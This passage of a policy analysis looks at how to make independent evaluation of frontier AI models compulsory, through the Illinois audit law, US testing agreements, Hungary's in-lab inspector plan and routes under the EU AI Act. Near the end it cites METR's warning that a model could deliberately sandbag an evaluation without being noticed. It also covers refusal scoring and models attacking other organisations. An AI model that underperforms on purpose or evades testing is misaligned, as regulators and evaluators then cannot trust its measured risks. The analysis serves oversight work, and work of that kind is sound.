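Soder and Oueslati add that small developers would benefit most from a larger market. A large company can employ its own cybersecurity experts, social scientists and biologists, while a small one has to buy much of this expertise. If more organisations offered it, prices should fall. This is plausible in the long run, but mandatory evaluation would probably raise prices at first, because companies would compete for the same few evaluators. Large companies could outbid small ones or reserve evaluators months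 in advance.

Soder and Oueslati also cite a forecast that the market for AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. That figure is weak evidence about the supply of people who can test a frontier model for biological risk, because AI assurance can include many simpler services, such as checking a recruitment tool for bias.

How quickly the supply of evaluators could grow depends on the type of work. A laboratory can buy computing power within weeks, but it may need years to find and train people who understand both language models and a dangerous field of science. If the duty took effect immediately, there would be a shortage of evaluators. If Parliament and the Council announced it two years in advance, laboratories would have time to recruit, and companies would have less excuse for failing to find an evaluator once it applied.

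### Accreditation, public money and transitional rules

Accreditation would turn the AI Office's scoring system into formal approval. Companies would know whom they could hire, and the Office would not have to argue about each evaluator after a release. Soder and Oueslati propose building such a scheme around the Office's existing network of evaluators, people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in workshops in December 2024 or April 2025. The Office would have to examine the members, because joining does not by itself show competence.

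Strict accreditation could worsen the shortage. If applicants needed three published evaluations of frontier models, for example, a new laboratory might never qualify, because companies would have little reason to give an unaccredited laboratory access to their models. The Office could accredit evaluators for one risk at a time and offer provisional accreditation to newcomers that worked alongside an experienced partner.

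Accreditation also cannot guarantee that a test is valid. Reuel told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. An accreditor can check whether a laboratory has qualified staff, secure computers and no financial dependence on the company, but it cannot promise that a low score in the laboratory means the model will be safe in ordinary use. This is a good reason to review the accreditation criteria often. It is a weaker reason for having no criteria, because an incompetent or dependent evaluator would make the results even less reliable.

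Public funding addresses the shortage more directly. The European Commission plans to create a European evaluation capacity, partly to build expertise within the EU. Soder and Oueslati had also suggested grants, competitions and government evaluation bodies, with France's national institute for AI security as one example to follow. Public money could keep specialists employed between model releases and pay for tests that no single company would fund, such as a good test for manipulation.

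Public funding would also reduce evaluators' financial dependence on companies, but a publicly funded laboratory would still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. It could also become dependent on the government. If the AI Office both accredited a laboratory and provided most of its income, the laboratory might hesitate to criticise the Office's methods. Funding from several governments, or from a body separate from the Office, would lower this risk.

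Independence rules could start loose and tighten as more evaluators enter the field. The Future of Life Institute proposed this for the Commission's own experts, whose past ties to companies would count against them only from August 2028. The same approach could work for evaluators that companies hire, but the rules would need to differ. The Commission has good reason to avoid an expert who recently worked for any AI company. But if Marram hires a laboratory that has just tested a competitor's model, that experience is mostly an advantage, as long as the laboratory protects both companies' secrets.

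The AI Office has suggested discussing cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators at the January workshop. Rotation can stop evaluators from becoming too friendly with the company's staff, but a laboratory with only two virologists can't rotate them for long. Disclosure is easier and can begin at once. If every evaluator had to publish its income from the company, the access it received and the number of days it had for testing, readers could at least give less weight to tests that were weak or done by an evaluator with a conflict of interest.

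Public funding should come first among these measures, because accreditation and stricter independence rules both reduce the number of eligible evaluators. Technopolis' contract runs out at the end of 2028, and FAR.AI's three-year contract will end at about the same time or soon afterwards. If the Commission tightened its independence rules in 2028 without renewing such contracts or funding new laboratories, it could lose some of its most experienced evaluators just as companies had to find more independent ones.

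## Laws and proposals that would make outside evaluation compulsory

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI companies to let an outsider check them every year. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It borrows many of its core obligations from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Those states require large developers to publish how they manage serious risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the important addition. The outsider verifies the company's conduct but does not have to test its models.

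### The Illinois audit

The audit duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Tern, the model from the earlier examples, exceeds the EU's threshold but not this one.

Under section 10 of the Illinois Act, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires the company to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. It does not require the auditor to measure what a model can do, or the company to have someone else measure it.

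The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. A company could apparently write that it relies on its own staff. It would have to disclose this publicly, because its transparency report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company explains the absence of outside evaluators only to the AI Office.

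Suppose Marram releases a successor to Tern in 2028, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. In its framework, Marram promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at the mock-network test. Its engineers record a 24% success rate, but the company releases the model without the safeguards. The auditor should discover the breach from the logs and report it. If Marram had instead raised its threshold to 30% before the release and published a justification, the auditor would have found that it complied, although the model would have been just as dangerous.

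The company chooses and pays the auditor. It may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". The rule presumably disqualifies an auditor that owns shares in the company, but perhaps not a consulting firm that earns money by helping clients adopt the company's products.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor could argue that these materials include the model, for example because the auditor needs it to confirm that a filter works as the framework describes. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

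Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions", so a company can apparently withhold sensitive findings even from the state. However, another clause protects unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to see some of them.

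A company can still release a model after an unfavorable audit, but the attorney general can sue it for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Marram has a turnover of €2 billion, so its first penalty would be less than 0.1% of turnover, compared with up to 3% under the AI Act. The company may worry more about the published report than about the fine.

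Two California bills concern AI evaluators, but neither would require developers to have their models tested. The version of SB 813 debated in 2025 would let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such a register could complement a law like the one in Illinois, which requires auditors to be competent but creates no body to approve them in advance.

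### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US federal government tests models directly, but only with the companies' consent. Its testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and had already renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), CAISI had by then reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That number is good evidence that companies cooperate, but it doesn't show much about how thorough the tests are, since an evaluation could be a quick automated test or weeks of red-teaming.

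In May, the White House was also considering compulsory evaluation before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the government's approval of new drugs. Such a rule would have been far stricter than the Illinois law, because a company could not have released a model that failed.

The administration's main step since then has been a voluntary agreement. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that President Trump and the Speaker of the House called the heads of AI companies to the White House after OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The Accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor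 of internal controls would not normally test models, so the Accord resembles the Illinois law, except that it has no penalties.

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged more access than the Accord seems to require. In a mid-September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to AI companies to verify their safety measures. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is the clearest sign so far that either company is carrying out its pledge.

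Unlike a visitor with a few days of access, an evaluator who stays for months can see how a company chooses its tests and what it does with bad results. But the company decides whom to invite and can end the arrangement. Shortly before making its pledge, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AISI prior access. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects to relying on good faith and commercial incentives for work that regulators should do.

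Elon Musk proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release. A rival would have the skills and computing power to do this, and good reason to look hard for faults. But it would also have reason to exaggerate them, and it would learn its competitor's secrets.

Even less intrusive cooperation raises problems under competition law. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Compulsory evaluation could create the same problem if the leading companies wrote the standards for outside tests, since they could choose ones that suited their own methods and that smaller firms would struggle to meet.

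Borak (2026) reported in early September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour rapidly evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight. Mark Zuckerberg doubted that companies needed to coordinate at all, arguing that they already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

### Hungary's plan for evaluators inside the laboratories

Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants governments to take over. In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), these experts could get involved while a company was still developing and testing a model. They could assess its risks and slow or stop its development if they considered it dangerous.

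Press accounts of the paper describe the evaluators differently. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, describes the presence of independent evaluators in frontier laboratories as compulsory. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, based on the same reporting, mentions only "involving external evaluators". Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that the evaluators would have security clearance and be vetted in advance. The evaluators are probably the members of FAST, in which case these accounts are consistent.

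If so, the plan is stricter than any of the three meanings of "mandatory" in the first section. FAST would work more like a team of inspectors than like the evaluators a company hires under the Code, and it could stop development long before there was a finished model to test. Its experts would need clear criteria for using that power, because stopping the training of a harmless model could cost a company a great deal of money, and an expert who feared making that mistake might never stop anything.

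The plan also has a geographical problem. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes frontier development as "currently concentrated overseas", and EU inspectors have no right to enter an office in San Francisco. The EU could make access a condition for selling a model in Europe, but a company might then delay its European release or give FAST access only to the models it intended to sell there.

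EU ministers responsible for telecommunications discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December. Amodei had just published another essay repeating his call for a slowdown and proposing legislation. Tanács said that when the head of a frontier laboratory writes such an essay, governments have to act. He wanted the EU to take a common position and start work on an international agreement.

Other ministers supported international cooperation more readily than compulsory outside evaluation. France's Anne Le Hénanff said Europe should help create a framework, and rejected the idea that AI safety is a matter only for other regions. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta called for a global understanding of risks such as AI-driven propaganda and autonomous weapons. Germany's Karsten Wildberger took the companies' calls for a slowdown seriously but said the decision was not Europe's to make while it was still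 trying to catch up. Poland's Dariusz Standerski said legislation was not the solution and asked for investment in cybersecurity.

The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, also focused on cybersecurity. This may be partly because Anthropic had just announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. None of the reported remarks supports FAST or formally rejects it.

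Finland and Estonia had come closer to Hungary's position in a letter before a meeting of EU leaders in November. They asked for an "independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models, and for EU measures to respond to serious incidents. This would add public testers, but not necessarily any new duty for companies.

Hungary's paper also proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model. Member states have been slow to designate the national authorities that enforce the AI Act. In November, the Armenian outlet Mitk reported that 16 countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for doing so. Hungary was one of six that had not even chosen an authority.

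The table compares the plan with the American arrangements. Where a cell contains "presumably", the answer is an inference from how the arrangement works.

| | Illinois law | CAISI agreements | White House Accord | Company pledges | Hungarian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Large frontier developers | Companies with an agreement | Six signatories | Anthropic and OpenAI | Frontier developers |
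| Who checks | Auditor chosen by the company | Federal testers | External auditor | Outside evaluators invited by the company | EU experts |
| What they examine | Compliance with the company's framework and the law | The model | Presumably internal controls | Safety measures | Risks during development and testing |
| Who pays | The company | Presumably the government for its own staff | Presumably the company | Depends on the arrangement | Undecided |
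| After a bad result | Publication, possible fine | No automatic consequence | No legal penalty | The company decides | Experts could slow or stop development |
| Can the company refuse? | No, from 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Turning the Code into law

The EU has ways to strengthen outside evaluation without new legislation, although each has legal limits. For example, Article 56, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to give the Code of Practice general validity through an implementing act, on which a committee of member state representatives votes. This assumes that the 2026 amendments left the power in place.

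A company that had not signed the Code would then find it harder to ignore. But it could still show compliance by other adequate means, because an implementing act cannot remove an option that the AI Act grants. The Code's exemptions would also remain.

The AI Office could first encourage a revision of the Code. For example, the Code could require companies to make a public call for evaluators, which it now gives only as an example of a proper search. This would be legally simple, but a revised Code would bind only the companies that accepted it, and they can refuse to sign, as Meta did with the first version.

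Article 56 also lets the Commission write common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but only if a code was not ready by August 2025 or the AI Office considers the code inadequate. The Code was ready in time, and the Commission judged it adequate soon afterwards, so the Office would have to justify changing its mind. The answers to its August questions about external evaluators might provide a reason, for example if they showed that most signatories had released their latest models without an outside test for biology.

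Common rules would probably be harder to avoid than a code, because the option of showing compliance by other means refers only to codes and standards. However, such rules could only spell out duties already in the Act. CCIA Europe has argued that the Commission's July regulation on evaluations created powers missing from the Act, and it could argue the same about common rules. A court might well agree, since Article 55 most likely leaves companies free to use their own testers.

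### Writing the duty into standards

A harmonised standard, written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request, could specify when a test needs an independent evaluator and how much time and access the evaluator should get. Companies would have more reason to follow the standard than the Code, because those that followed it would be presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. As with the Code, they could still choose to show compliance another way.

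Standards also take a long time to write. Jordamøn reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were unfinished. Frontier model testing is a younger field than most of those the high-risk standards cover, and its methods may change before the standards bodies can agree on them.

If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request or fail to deliver, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications itself. A provider that departs from these must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Marram would find this difficult if the specifications required an independent tester. It could show that its biologists were as skilled as any outsider, but it could hardly show that they were as independent, so it would have to argue that only the quality of the results matters.

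### Acting against one company

If a single provider offers to have its model evaluated by an outside party, the Commission can also make that offer binding under Article 93, as in the earlier example of Marram.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to host outside evaluators, and the Commission has questioned both companies about their models' attacks on other organisations. If it opened a case under Article 93, it could ask them to turn their pledges into commitments that specify details such as who chooses the evaluators, how long they stay and what they may report. Neither company could then drop the arrangement without risking a fine.

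This route requires no new legislation and can take account of what went wrong at each company. But the company has to make an offer, and the Commission has to find a systemic risk that the evaluators would help address. It would also leave competitors with fewer obligations, so a company that disclosed its bad behavior might end up with permanent evaluators while a more secretive one had none.

### Amending the Act

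Only an amendment to the Act could establish, without reasonable doubt, a general duty to undergo outside evaluation. Parliament and the Council could amend Article 55 to require that evaluations include tests by an independent body, with minimum terms for time and access. They could also change "may" to "shall" in Article 92, requiring the Commission to test every model with systemic risk. FAST would need a broader amendment, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development.

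The Omnibus of 2026 shows that the EU can amend the Act quickly when governments want to, since negotiators reached agreement after about six months. But they were mostly postponing obligations, and even that agreement nearly failed because Germany's chancellor wanted to exempt AI in regulated products from the Act entirely. France and Italy supported him, and all three governments had opposed binding rules for models in 2023.

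TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to make Europe more competitive. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, so its reluctance matters as much as the governments'. The incidents of summer 2026 have made AI safety more urgent, but the ministers' remarks in December show little agreement on what to do about it.

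An amendment would also take time. If the Commission proposed one in mid-2027, negotiations took eight months, and evaluators then had two years to recruit staff, the duty would apply from early 2030. The other routes could be used until then.

### The objections

Cost is a weak objection to compulsory evaluation for the largest companies. The labour for a full test of one model would cost about €130,000 on the earlier assumptions about staffing and pay, or €260,000 if preparation takes as much work as testing. The higher figure is 0.013% of Marram's turnover. Evaluators could charge much more while they are scarce, and a start-up would find the expense harder to bear than Marram would. The EU could copy Illinois and exempt companies below a certain revenue, although a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

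Delay could cost a company far more than the evaluation fees. If it releases its model a month after a competitor, it may permanently lose customers. A rule that applied to everyone would reduce this disadvantage, and exempting minor updates, as the Code does, would avoid many delays. Evaluators could also start before the model was finished, then repeat the most important tests on the released version, since early versions can score lower.

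Protecting trade secrets is difficult but possible. Illinois lets companies keep documents on their own premises, and Hungary wants evaluators to have security clearance. Testing on the company's own machines also helps with security, although tests need strict containment wherever they run.

But restrictions meant to protect secrets can make a test useless. In its submission on the Commission's draft regulation, the Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", so o3 could have deliberately done badly without METR noticing. A law that made evaluation compulsory but let companies restrict evaluators to an API might produce many results with the same weakness. Such a law would therefore have to guarantee deeper access, at least for the most capable models.

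Friction with the United States is the hardest political objection, because most of the affected companies are American. TNW reports that Washington increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. The EU has a weak bargaining position because it has no frontier companies of its own, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* points out. A company could respond to a strict evaluation requirement by keeping its best model out of Europe. This would also hurt European businesses, since experts consulted by the AI Office described less advanced models as an imperfect substitute.

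Illinois's law may offer a partial solution. It lets companies comply by following a federal law instead if that law requires equivalent audits and meets other conditions. The EU could similarly accept a test by CAISI or AISI if the tester had adequate access and shared the full results with the AI Office. American companies would then have less reason to complain about duplicate tests, and scarce evaluators would have less work. But both institutes depend on the companies' consent, and the EU would have to trust foreign governments to pass on unwelcome findings. It would still need to be able to run its own test in case they did not.

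Martino Lena makes a different objection, that adding evaluators solves little if they apply the developers' standards. Her example is from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but it is a judgement about which error is worse, and the system card does not distinguish it from a technical decision.

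Such choices can decide the outcome. In the earlier black-box test of Tern, the model retrieved the file in two of fifty runs and refused in forty. Its success rate is 4% if refusals count as failures and 84% if they count as successes. Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the points where companies make such judgements. Companies would have to explain each choice but could still make it themselves.

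Her proposal would make outside tests easier to compare, whether or not they were compulsory. It would not replace outside tests, because a company can explain its scoring rule perfectly and still run a poor test. An evaluator who is free to choose the method can also report both figures, 4% and 84%. A law requiring outside evaluation would therefore have to give the evaluator, not the company, the final say on how to test and score the model.
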